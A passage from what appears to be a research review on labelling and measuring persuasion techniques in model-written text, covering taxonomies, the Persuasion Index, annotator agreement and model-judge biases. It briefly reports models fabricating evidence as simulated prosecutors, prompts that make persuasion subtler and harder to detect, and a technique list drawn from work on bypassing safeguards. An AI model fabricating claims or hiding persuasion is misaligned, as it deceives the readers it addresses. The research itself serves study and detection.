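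The most difficult choice is what kind of fact a label should record. "Loaded language" describes wording, while "straw man" names a fallacy and so requires the annotator to judge whether an argument is fair. Da San Martino and colleagues define obfuscation as *deliberately* unclear wording, which is hard to apply to a language model because it is a claim about intent. They kept only techniques that an annotator can judge from the article alone. They therefore excluded card stacking, the selective presentation of facts that favour one side, because detecting it requires outside information.

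Labels for falsehood also need outside information. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, could apply such labels because they gave their models a closed file of evidence. The models played prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, including that of a man charged with murder during a ghost scare in 1804. In that case, a model asserted that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night in question. An annotator without the file would have labelled this claim as ordinary evidence, but when checked against the file it counted as a fabrication.

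### The main schemes

Aristotle's three appeals, to reason, character and emotion, are the shortest scheme in regular use. The scheme is easy to remember and covers most persuasive sentences, but it groups very different techniques under one label. For example, a sound proof and a forged statistic both count as appeals to reason.

The propaganda lists are much more specific. Da San Martino and colleagues compiled 18 techniques for news articles, most of them faults, such as name calling or offering only two options when there are more. Organisers of a 2020 research competition cut the list to 14 because some techniques were rare. According to *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024), they merged red herrings and straw men with whataboutism, dropped obfuscation, and combined "bandwagon" with "reductio ad Hitlerum". The last merger makes little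 rhetorical sense, because a bandwagon appeal recommends something because everyone is doing it, while a reductio ad Hitlerum condemns something because hated people like it. But the original corpus contained only 17 bandwagon appeals, too few to train a classifier well.

A 2023 version separated these techniques again and arranged 23 of them in six broad groups. A later extension added appeal to pity and false equivalence, for a total of 25. Piskorski and colleagues use the extended list:

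| Group | What it covers | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets people instead of the topic | Name calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation |
| Justification | Supports a statement with an explanation or appeal | Appeals to patriotism, authority, popularity, fear or prejudice, and values |
| Simplification | Oversimplifies causes, consequences or choices | Causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma, false equivalence |
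| Distraction | Draws attention away from the topic | Straw man, whataboutism, red herring, appeal to pity |
| Call | Urges the reader to act or think in some way | Slogan, conversation killer, appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Uses loaded, vague or exaggerated language | Loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

Some techniques are much more common than others. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) reports that loaded language and name calling made up 38% of the labels in the main training corpus for the 23-technique list. The study left out seven techniques that each accounted for less than 2%. Using only the six broad groups partly avoids the shortage of examples, but researchers then can't tell an appeal to fear from an appeal to authority.

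A text can use a technique on these lists and still be true. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) matches 20 of the 23 techniques, seven of them only partly, to entries in a separate list of 48 misinformation strategies. It attributes the difference between the lists to their source material, since propaganda researchers describe rhetoric in news that may well be true, while fact-checked misinformation often contains degraded or fake evidence.

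The third scheme is a list of 40 techniques that Yi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, in work on bypassing models' safeguards. It draws on everyday influence as well as public argument, and includes evidence, logical appeals, expert endorsement, compliments, storytelling, favours, shared values, threats and false promises. Some techniques make sense only over several turns, such as "foot-in-the-door", which means making a small request to prepare the way for a larger one.

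Wei and colleagues replaced one of the 40 entries, "exploiting weakness", with three narrower ones. They class 31 of the resulting 42 techniques as acceptable and 11 as misaligned, meaning distortive or coercive. The acceptable ones include appealing to guilt and fear, applying time pressure, and creating a sense of shortage. Researchers who study manipulation would count several of these as manipulative cues, because guilt and false urgency can weaken a reader's reasoning. The term "framing" can also cause confusion, because this list uses it only for stressing the gains or losses of a choice, while framing more generally means selecting and emphasizing aspects of a matter.

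#### One passage under three schemes

The invented reply about the standing desk receives different labels under each scheme. The propaganda labels here come from the 25-technique list.

| Words in the passage | Aristotle | Propaganda list | 40-technique scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not just tired, you're running on empty" | Emotion | Loaded language or exaggeration | Negative emotion appeal |
| "Surveys suggest that four in ten office workers feel the same" | Reason | Possibly appeal to popularity | Evidence-based persuasion, social proof |
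| "A standing desk may help" | Character, if the caution seems honest | None | None |
| "most people who try one never go back" | Reason | Appeal to popularity | Social proof |
| The whole passage | None | Causal oversimplification, at a stretch | None |

The survey sentence is the hardest to label. Da San Martino and colleagues give a poll result ("57% say yes") as an example of a bandwagon appeal, which suggests that the survey figure should count as an appeal to popularity. But their definition requires an invitation to join in, and nobody would choose to be tired. If that label doesn't apply, no other label on the propaganda list does. Under the 40-technique scheme, an annotator who didn't check the figure would label the sentence as evidence. The correct label is "false information" because the figure is made up, which an annotator can't tell from the wording alone.

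The schemes also disagree about appeals to popularity, such as the claim that most people never go back. The propaganda tradition treats this kind of appeal as a dubious way to justify a statement, while Wei and colleagues class it as acceptable, assuming the claim about the majority is accurate. Two studies of the same text could therefore report a suspicious technique or a harmless one, depending on which list they used.

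None of the schemes has a good label for the passage's omission of other causes of tiredness. Causal oversimplification comes closest, but the passage never names a cause. Card stacking would fit best, but Da San Martino and colleagues excluded it from their scheme.

### The Persuasion Index

The schemes so far require a person or a trained model to decide whether a technique is present. Gong and colleagues' Persuasion Index instead uses fixed rules and word lists, so anyone who applies it to the same text gets the same scores. It divides its 15 dimensions into 55 *sub-features*, each of which measures a narrower set of cues.

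| Appeal | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Reason | Evidence, specificity, logic and cohesion, argumentation, opponent's view |
| Character | Authority and credibility, politeness, commitment, style |
| Emotion | Sentiment, impact, engagement, reciprocity, scarcity and urgency, propaganda |

#### From words to scores

Gong and colleagues used existing resources where they could, such as published ratings of how concrete words are. For the other sub-features, they wrote short seed lists based on theories of persuasion. The seed list for causal connectives included words like "because" and "therefore". They then asked GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to suggest additions, using seven prompts per category to cover formal and colloquial words and phrases, specialist terms, archaic forms and inflections. The model rated its confidence in each suggestion.

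Three of the researchers checked a sample of 218 suggestions and rejected 68% of the low-confidence ones and 31% of the medium-confidence ones. The team then discarded the low-confidence words, reviewed the 1,440 medium-confidence words by hand and accepted the high-confidence words after a spot check. The paper gives a rejection rate of 5.4% for high-confidence words, but its counts, 8 out of 52, give 15.4%. The accepted high-confidence words may therefore include more unsuitable ones than the published rate implies.

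The finished program makes no calls to a generative model. For cues that it counts, the score is

score = 1 − e^(−kr), with k = 0.5,

where r is the number of matches per 100 tokens (roughly, words). No matches give 0, two per 100 give 0.63 and eight give 0.98. The curve flattens, so the first few matches matter most and a writer can't raise the score much further by repeating a cue. Rarer cues receive only a 0 or a 1. The program reverses the scores of features that should weaken an appeal, such as hedges under authority, and then averages the sub-features to get a score for each dimension.

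The formula is sensitive to length. The standing-desk passage has 33 words, so a single match gives r = 3.03 and a score of 0.78. One match in a passage ten times as long would score only 0.14. A short chatbot reply could therefore look far more rhetorical than a long essay on this scale.

The passage also shows how word lists can misclassify text. The cues for scarcity include "just", as in "just three left", so "not just tired" would match. The cues for national identity, a technique listed under propaganda, include "people", so "most people" would match. "Most people" also matches a cue for consensus, which Gong and colleagues place under authority and credibility, though a reader would probably call it social proof. "May" lowers the authority score but raises the politeness score, because it counts as a way of not imposing on the reader.

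#### How well the scores hold up

To test whether the scores match human judgment, Gong and colleagues paired texts that scored high on a dimension with texts that scored low. An annotator who couldn't see the scores picked the text in each pair that showed more of the quality being measured, and agreed with the Index in 249 of 289 pairs (86%). Agreement was perfect for politeness, sentiment and style, but only 65% for specificity. Too few texts acknowledged an opposing view to test that dimension properly. The test was fairly easy because the texts in each pair came from opposite ends of the scale, so it doesn't show that the Index can rank two texts with similar scores.

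The team also split each word list into two halves and scored the same arguments with each. The average scores for the 30 sub-features correlated at 0.90 between the halves, meaning only that sub-features with a high average under one half tended to have a high average under the other. Scores for individual arguments agreed much less, with correlations below 0.35 for 28 of the 30 sub-features and close to zero for several. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a writer who uses "because" has less need of "since", and the two words may fall into different halves. Even so, researchers should be wary of drawing conclusions from one sub-feature in one short text.

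#### Predicting which arguments succeed

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict success in four datasets, each with its own definition of success. They trained a simple statistical model, logistic regression, on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. They compared it with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model given no training examples, and with RoBERTa, a small language model trained on each dataset.

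| Dataset | What counts as success | Index, 55 sub-features | GPT-4o | RoBERTa, mean of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg1 (11,650 pairs of forum arguments) | Crowd workers find it the more convincing of two | 77.5% | 85.5% | 69.7% |
| ChangeMyView (8,526 Reddit replies) | The original poster reports a changed view | 58.5% | 52.8% | 51.0% |
| IBM Argument Quality (14,003 arguments) | It has the higher quality rating of two | 59.0% | 65.0% | 54.3% |
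| Anthropic Persuasion (3,882 annotated arguments) | A reader's agreement rises by more than one point | 53.3% | 32.8% | 54.0% |

The percentages are the share of predictions that were correct. The Index does best at predicting which argument people will judge more convincing, and much worse at predicting whether an argument will change their opinion. In the Anthropic data, GPT-4o called almost every argument persuasive and was right about a third of the time, so only about a third of the arguments can have succeeded. Always predicting failure would have been right about 67% of the time. When the model using the Index predicted success, it was right 36% of the time, barely better than chance. The comparison with GPT-4o in that row therefore reflects GPT-4o's tendency to call arguments persuasive more than the strength of the Index.

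The next table shows how each of the 15 dimension scores relates to an argument's success. A positive number means that arguments that scored higher on that dimension tended to do better, with the other dimensions held constant. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Dimension | UKPConvArg1 | ChangeMyView | IBM | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.49* | 0.15* | 0.14* | −0.03 |
| Logic and cohesion | 0.49* | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
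| Sentiment | 0.26* | −0.03 | 0.22* | −0.03 |
| Engagement | −0.14* | −0.02 | −0.27* | −0.06 |
| Propaganda | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.12* |

A coefficient of 0.49 means that raising a score by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^0.49, or about 1.6. Gong and colleagues describe evidence, sentiment, and logic and cohesion as broadly positive predictors. Their coefficients support this best for evidence, which has a clear positive association in three of the four datasets. Logic and cohesion is a clear predictor only in the first dataset. Engagement, which covers personal pronouns, questions and vivid imagery, is the only one of these five dimensions whose coefficient has the same sign in all four datasets, and that sign is negative. Gong and colleagues caution that such words may be poor evidence of whether readers were engaged.

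The associations also vary by topic. Evidence had its largest coefficient, 1.48, in arguments about banning plastic bottles, while sentiment ranked highest in a debate over who founded Singapore. These associations do not establish that adding evidence cues would make an argument more persuasive. Length was one of the strongest predictors in the forum data, and removing it worsened the predictions about as much as removing the whole style dimension.

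### What a trained reader notices

Close reading is the detailed interpretation of a small number of texts, usually by someone with literary or linguistic training. *An Ethical and Rhetorical Framework to Analyze LLM-generated Texts* (Raffini, Macori and colleagues, 2026) offers a systematic version for model output. It links 32 figures of speech to ten functions, which it defines partly by their likely effect on readers. The functions are trustworthiness, apology, proximity, fairness, diversification, ambiguity, explanation, emphasis, poetic effect and structure. A figure can serve several functions, and the links are suggestions that the analyst must confirm in context.

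Two of the researchers applied the framework to ten argumentative essays by ChatGPT, five on robot care for the elderly and five on the four-day week. They found 57 enumerations, 49 antitheses and 45 climaxes (series that build in intensity), often in groups of three. Emphasis was the most common function, with a total of 201, followed by structure with 169. They concluded that the essays rely too heavily on emphasis.

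These totals are weaker evidence than the reading they are based on, because the ranking depends on which functions each device is linked to. Each of the 57 lists adds a point to emphasis, structure, explanation and trustworthiness, and different links would give a different ranking. The researchers also compared the essays with what they would expect of argumentative writing, and did not annotate any human essays on the same topics.

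Raffini and colleagues' most useful findings concern what the figures accomplish. The essays contained 18 examples of *excusatio*, in which a writer anticipates an objection and answers it. Many of the answers were circular. An invented example is: "Some fear that care robots will leave old people lonely, but robots are needed precisely because so many old people are lonely." The Persuasion Index scores text higher when it acknowledges an opposing view and follows it with a word such as "however", so an empty reply would raise the score as much as a strong one. Raffini and colleagues also found that many of the essays' maxims were clichés and that the items in a list often added nothing to one another.

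Appraisal analysis, which the linguists James Martin and Peter White set out in the 2000s, is a more general method for studying evaluation in language. The analyst asks what feelings or judgments a passage expresses, how much room it leaves for other opinions, and how far it raises or lowers the intensity. In the standing-desk reply, "running on empty" is a more intense way to say "tired". "Surveys suggest" leaves room for other opinions partly by attributing the claim to someone else.

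Appraisal analysts also distinguish evaluation that a text states outright from evaluation that readers must infer. "Most people who try one never go back" can recommend a desk without using any word of praise, so a list of positive words would miss the recommendation. The same words about a restaurant would be strong criticism, and readers need to know something about desks and restaurants to understand the difference.

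This kind of reading is slow. Raffini and colleagues annotated ten of the 62 essays, on the grounds that the essays were very similar, whereas the Index can score thousands of texts. The reading is also hard to repeat. The two readers worked together and settled every label by discussion, so there is no record of how often they would have disagreed on their own. Raffini and colleagues argue that reproducibility is the wrong standard for an interpretation, which gains its authority from expertise and from accountability to other experts. But other experts can hold a reader accountable only if they can see where a different reading was possible. Labeling the essays independently before the discussion would have preserved that information with little extra work.

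Close reading works best on a sample drawn from a larger automated count. The count shows where a cue such as "however" is common, and a reader can then check whether the word introduces an answer or only appears where an answer should be.

### Is giving a reason a persuasion technique?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get to the airport, and it replies, "Take the train, because roadworks have doubled the bus journey this week." The reply gives a relevant fact and a sound reason, so the 40-technique scheme classifies it as evidence-based persuasion and a logical appeal. The propaganda lists have no entry for it. Da San Martino and colleagues even define an appeal to authority as citing an authority *without any other supporting evidence*, so a sentence that also gave good evidence would not count as one.

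There is a strong case for counting the reply as persuasion, because it recommends a course of action and gives the traveller a reason to follow it, which fits any ordinary definition of a persuasion technique. Leaving reasons out could also mean ignoring what persuades most, as the importance of facts in the AI Security Institute's political experiments suggests. The Persuasion Index results give weak support to the same view. In 8,800 simulated trials, Wei and colleagues found that logical appeals were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation and false information, after adjusting for differences between cases and prompts. However, the juror was a language model, so the trials show little about human readers.

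An analyst also can't exclude good reasons from the persuasion techniques without deciding which reasons are good. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) applied the 40-technique scheme to explanations that models wrote in support of wrong answers. In one set of GPT-4's explanations, logical appeals were more than 15 times as common as social proof. An analyst who didn't count logic as a persuasion technique would have found almost no persuasion in these misleading explanations.

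One objection to counting facts and reasons as persuasion techniques is that the category becomes too broad. Nearly all informative writing gives facts or reasons, so such a scheme would also count weather forecasts and repair manuals as persuasion. Poungpeth and colleagues report techniques in almost every reply to everyday questions, which may alarm people who associate persuasion with sales talk, even where the technique is a relevant statistic. A developer could lower that rate by making the model withhold its reasons, but a traveller told to take the train would then have no way to judge the advice.

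The techniques also differ morally. A reader can check a reason and reject it, whereas false urgency works by discouraging the reader from checking at all. If manipulation means getting around a person's capacity to reason, giving them a sound reason is close to the opposite. A scheme that groups both techniques under one heading hides the distinction that regulators care about most.

Researchers disagree about whether to count evidence and reasoning as persuasion techniques, partly because they use the count for different purposes. A study of influence has to include them because they may account for much of it, but in an audit for manipulation they mostly obscure the results. Suppose that 90 out of 100 replies contain evidence or logic, and that the number containing guilt or false urgency rises from 2 to 6, all of them among those 90. The share of replies containing any technique stays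 at 90%, while the share containing guilt or false urgency triples. Researchers can serve both purposes by labelling evidence and reasoning but reporting them separately from the other techniques.

Separate reporting still doesn't capture which facts a reply leaves out. Suppose the train costs three times as much as the bus and the chatbot doesn't mention it. The fact it gives is still true, its reason is still valid and its labels are unchanged, but it has steered a traveller on a tight budget to the wrong choice.

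## Whether people and models can label rhetoric reliably

A count of appeals to fear is unreliable if a second reader would count twice as many in the same replies. Researchers therefore ask two or more annotators to label the same texts separately, and measure how much their labels agree. They also use *model judges*, language models that label or compare texts in place of human annotators, and test them by comparing their labels with people's.

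### Kappa and the F1 score

The simplest measure, the percentage of texts on which two annotators agree, is misleading when a technique is rare. Suppose that two annotators each mark false urgency in 10 out of 100 replies, and that they agree on 90 of the replies. If they had scattered their marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Both would mark a given reply 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and both would leave it unmarked 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

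κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is low because each annotator confirmed only half of the other's marks. Both marked the same 5 replies, each marked another 5 alone, and neither marked the remaining 85. An annotator who marked nothing would also agree with either of them on 90 replies, but with a kappa of 0.

The F1 score compares one set of labels with a reference set that is treated as correct. It combines *precision*, the share of labels in the first set that are correct, with *recall*, the share of the reference labels that the first set includes.

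F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the first annotator's marks are correct, the second has a precision of 5 ÷ 10, a recall of 5 ÷ 10 and an F1 of 0.50. The 85 replies that neither annotator marked don't affect these scores. F1 doesn't correct for chance. If half of the texts in a test contain the technique, a program that marks every text has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so a score near 0.67 on that test is no better than marking every text.

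### Rare techniques disappear in an average

If two annotators check a reply for 25 techniques and each finds two that the other doesn't, they still agree that the other 21 are absent. Their agreement is therefore 84%, even though they found no technique in common.

Average F1 scores can mislead in a similar way. A *micro* average pools all the labels before calculating F1, so common techniques dominate it. A *macro* average calculates F1 for each technique and takes the mean. If a program has an F1 of 0.80 on 900 cases of loaded language and misses all 20 straw men, its micro F1 is about 0.79 and its macro F1 is 0.40.

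For their Slavic corpus, Piskorski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to name the technique in phrases that annotators had already marked. On the Polish texts, its micro F1 was 0.35 and its macro F1 was 0.18. It scored 0.68 on loaded language, with 461 examples, and 0 on straw men, with 38. In a later experiment with larger models, the Bulgarian test set contained only one example of an appeal to time, so a score for that technique means little.

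### How far trained annotators agree

Da San Martino and colleagues published the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, a set of 451 annotated news articles, in 2019. Annotators had to find each propagandistic phrase as well as label its technique. Kappa doesn't suit that task, so the researchers used gamma, which compares both the position and the label of each phrase and tends to give low values. Four professional annotators worked in two pairs. The members of each pair read about 220 articles separately, then met with a consolidator to discuss every marked phrase and agree on a final version.

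| Comparison | Phrases only | Phrases and labels |
|---|---|---|
| First pair, before discussion | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Second pair, before discussion | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| First pair's members, each against the final version | 0.58 and 0.74 | 0.54 and 0.72 |
| Second pair's members, each against the final version | 0.76 and 0.42 | 0.74 and 0.39 |

The rise after consolidation is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because each annotator helped write the final version. To test the procedure's reliability, a second team would have to repeat all of it on the same articles so that researchers could compare the two final versions.

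Most of the disagreement was over phrases that only one annotator marked. Agreement fell only slightly when the labels also had to match, so the annotators seldom gave different labels to the same phrase. After discussion, the teams kept 5,921 of the 11,122 phrases that only one person had marked. On those counts, such phrases account for about four in five of the corpus's 7,485 final labels, so one person working alone would have missed many of them.

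#### Error or a difference between readers

Annotators seem to miss some phrases by mistake, especially when they accept them as soon as a colleague points them out. They also seem to have different thresholds, since the teams kept 70% of the phrases that one annotator alone had marked but only 31% of another's. More careful reading would not remove disagreement that comes from annotators' own views. In earlier trials, Da San Martino and colleagues found that the average annotator was unlikely to call a text propaganda if it expressed views the annotator shared.

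Reliability also depends on the technique. An annotator who overlooks a deadline in a reply has made a mistake, because its presence is a matter of fact. Whether "bureaucrat" is loaded language depends partly on how the word sounds to the reader. Only someone who understands both things being compared can recognize a false equivalence, which Piskorski and colleagues list among the hardest techniques to detect.

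Researchers could separate oversights from real disagreements by showing annotators the phrases they left unmarked and asking again, before any discussion. Annotators who change their answer had probably overlooked the phrase. If they keep their first answer, the disagreement is a finding, because audiences for persuasive texts differ in the same way. It would then be better to report that three out of five readers saw an appeal to fear than to record a majority label.

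### How well models label techniques

Piskorski and colleagues also tested how well five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, could find the six broad groups of techniques in single sentences without training examples. Their micro F1 ranged from about 0.25 to 0.40. Most scores for attacks on reputation and manipulative wording were between 0.4 and 0.5, while scores for distraction, which is hard to spot without the surrounding text, never exceeded 0.28.

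Newer models are not necessarily better at labelling rhetoric. In *Using LLMs for Pre-Annotation of Emotional Manipulation Techniques in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Butkienė, Šukys and colleagues had four experts label 14 techniques in 1,000 Lithuanian news comments. The experts' agreement was 0.59 on a measure that corrects for chance. The best model, GPT-4.1, had a mean F1 of 0.49, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (0.42), GPT-5.4 (0.35), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.31) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.24). The comparison favours GPT-4.1 because the researchers had refined their prompts on that model. Its lead over GPT-5.4 and Gemini could also be due to chance.

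The prompts caused many of the errors. When a prompt named a single technique, GPT-4.1 tended to report it whether or not it was there. About 97% of its slogan labels were wrong, and stricter instructions reduced that only to 87%. The output also varied between identical runs. Even with the randomness setting at zero, each of five runs missed between 21% and 38% of the passages that at least one of them found.

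### Whether model-written persuasion is harder to detect

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, built a benchmark called Persuaficial to answer this question. They took persuasive texts by people and had four models produce new versions under four instructions:

- paraphrase the text and keep its level of persuasion
- rewrite it so that the persuasion is subtler and harder to detect
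- rewrite it for a stronger persuasive effect
- write a short persuasive text from a one-sentence factual summary of the original.

The result was about 65,000 texts in six languages. The same four models then served as detectors and judged whether each text was persuasive. Half of the texts in every test were non-persuasive. These are F1 scores for two of the detectors on two of the English collections:

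| Collection and detector | Human | Paraphrase | Subtler | Stronger | From summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| News, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ChangeMyView, GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| ChangeMyView, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Across all the English data, F1 was about 20% lower for the subtle rewrites than for human texts and about 10% higher for texts written from a summary. The pattern was the same in the other five languages. Persuasion by these models was therefore harder to detect than human persuasion only when the prompt asked for subtlety, and was easier to detect when the prompt simply asked for persuasion.

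Gemini's scores on texts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView are all close to 0.67, the score a model would get by calling every text persuasive, so its apparent resistance to subtle rewriting may only mean that it labelled nearly all of them persuasive. It is also unclear how much of the persuasion the subtle rewrites hid and how much they removed. Two annotators checked 400 of the English texts and accepted 88%, but they had to judge whether each text followed its instruction, so they knew which ones were supposed to be subtly persuasive.

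#### How the language differs

Modzelewski and colleagues also compared each model-written English text with its human original on 196 linguistic features. For each feature, they calculated Cohen's d, the average difference between the paired texts divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The models repeated words less and used more varied content words and fewer function words, such as "of" and "the". For GPT-4.1 Mini, d for the variety of content words was 0.82 in paraphrases and 1.41 in texts written from a summary. Stronger rewrites contained more comparatives and superlatives, subtle rewrites contained "might" more often, and texts written from a summary contained more commands.

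The low repetition is compatible with Massaro's finding that models reuse stock phrases, because an 80-word text can avoid repeating itself and still contain the same phrases as thousands of other texts. Most of these differences probably have little to do with persuasion. They resemble the dense style that Reinhart and colleagues found in ordinary continuations, and Modzelewski and colleagues did not try to separate persuasive habits from general ones.

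### Recognising a technique and predicting its success

A judge that can recognise an appeal to fear may be unable to predict whether it will persuade anyone, although researchers often treat these two tasks as one.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to label whether replies from ChangeMyView appealed to reason, emotion or character. On a sample of 100 replies, the model agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa was 0.57 with one annotator and 0.74 with the other, and the kappa between the two annotators was 0.66.

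That result is weaker than it looks, because the figures pool the three labels. GPT-5.1 labeled about 97% of all the replies as appealing to reason and about a third as appealing to character. Someone who marked only reason in every reply, without reading any of them, would reach a pooled kappa of roughly 0.5 with GPT-5.1. Separate figures for emotion and character would be more informative.

To test prediction, Chen and colleagues gave eight models a post and one reply, and asked each model to say, as the poster, whether the reply had changed its view. Half of the 6,032 replies had changed the real poster's view. The models' agreement with the posters ranged from a kappa of 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5, or 54% to 59% accuracy. GLM-4.7's mistakes were mostly rejecting arguments that had worked, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's were mostly accepting arguments that had failed. When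 the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight predicted fewer changes of mind.

People and models both tended to favour longer replies and replies with links. People were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's, while the models preferred replies with similar vocabulary. Chen and colleagues also conclude that models give too little weight to emotion, since replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of models. This evidence is thin because there were only about 60 such replies, 1% of the data.

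The low kappas don't establish that models predict persuasion worse than people do, because the study had no human forecasters and each label records the reaction of one poster, which another person might also fail to predict. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models were competitive with people at this task. In the paper's own experiments, five models scored pairs of replies for persuasiveness without any context, and the successful reply got the higher score only 54% to 57% of the time. A model judge's persuasiveness score is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect on readers, even if the same judge labels techniques well.

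### Known errors of model judges

#### Length and position

Many studies have found that model judges prefer longer texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four model judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and 57% after the researchers held the summaries to a fixed length. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, human annotators rated some pairs of responses as ties. When the judges picked a winner in those pairs, they chose the longer response 69% of the time.

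In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave seven judges tests from CALM, a collection that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. Swapping the order changed 37% and 21% of verdicts by two older judges, but at most 6% by five models from 2026, beyond the verdicts that changed by chance. The newer judges also penalised padding, which the oldest one rewarded. The padding result doesn't necessarily contradict the results for summaries, since a longer summary may contain more of the article, while padding adds no content.

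#### Tone

Several 2026 papers, including *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. The size of this effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues found that definitive words such as "certainly" did not reliably affect whether a reply changed the models' views, though they helped slightly with people. Emotional tone has clearer effects. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still changed the newest judges' verdicts, as did adding an invented citation to the better answer.

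These errors are a particular problem in research on rhetoric because tone and citations, which are irrelevant when a judge is checking arithmetic, are part of what researchers want to measure. If an angry tone affects a judge's answer about which text has better evidence, the answer mixes two features that the study needs to measure separately.

#### Texts by the judge's own family

A judge's preference for its own developer's models is hard to measure because those models may really write better answers. Researchers therefore compare a judge's opinion of its own family's texts with other judges' opinion of the same texts. The results vary:

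| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on medical answers | Every judge ranked its own answers higher than other judges did |
| *CAREBench* (2026), on child safety | Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly lenient towards their own families |
| *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Gemma and Llama favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points; Qwen marked its own down by 2.8 |
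| Zarei and colleagues, on summaries | No overall preference by the one judge that had also written summaries |

The preference is common but not universal, and often small. In the medical study, hiding the models' names reduced it by only about 8%, which suggests that judges respond to something in the texts themselves.

### Remedies

The most important safeguard is a set of human labels that nobody used while writing or adjusting the judge's prompt. Researchers can then report the judge's precision and recall for each technique. A random sample often has too few examples of rare techniques, since 200 texts will contain only about two examples of a technique found in 1% of texts. Adding texts that an annotator or judge has flagged as possibly containing a technique would supply more examples, but researchers still need the random sample to estimate how many cases the judge misses.

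A judge comparing two texts should see them in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie if the verdict changes. Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "equal" and had them reflect on each criterion before choosing, which reduced order effects by 44% to 65%. These steps make verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily correct. Length is harder to control. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests cutting responses to a fixed length, but that could remove a closing appeal. A study of rhetoric should instead ask the models for texts of similar length and check the lengths.

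Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each mislabel 20% of texts independently, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time, but if they all mislabel the same texts, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that models' predictions agreed more with each other than with people's reactions, with kappas between pairs of models from 0.19 to 0.55. Models may therefore all agree on a wrong label, so even unanimous labels need checking against people's.

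The judge should also come from outside the set of models under test. Chen and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 to label the replies because it was not one of their eight test models, but its developer also made two of the eight, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5. A judge from a developer with no model in the study would have been safer.

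## Framing and the comparison of paired requests

A list of persuasion techniques captures little of a text's framing, because annotators mark the words in the text, while framing also depends partly on what the writer left out. Researchers therefore study framing mostly by comparing a text with its source, or with the same model's reply to a request that differs in one detail.

### Equivalence and emphasis

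*Equivalence framing* states a fact in one of several logically equivalent wordings, usually as a gain or a loss. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and asked people to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Most people (72%) chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

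*Emphasis framing* is the choice of which aspects to include and stress. In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman defined it as making some aspects of reality more prominent to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do. Two emphasis frames need not be equivalent. A report on a new airport that covers jobs and one that covers noise can both be accurate and share no facts. Word order can also change the emphasis. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a speech that was well received but included controversial claims. The speech sounds better when the controversial claims are mentioned first and the good reception second.

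The invented reply about the standing desk shows how framing differs from other changes to a text:

| Change | New wording |
|---|---|
| Equivalence framing | "Surveys suggest that six in ten office workers don't feel this way. A standing desk may help, and a minority of people who try one go back." |
| Emphasis framing | "Surveys suggest that four in ten office workers are running on empty, and you're one of them. What is your employer doing about it? A standing desk may help, and most people who try one never go back." |
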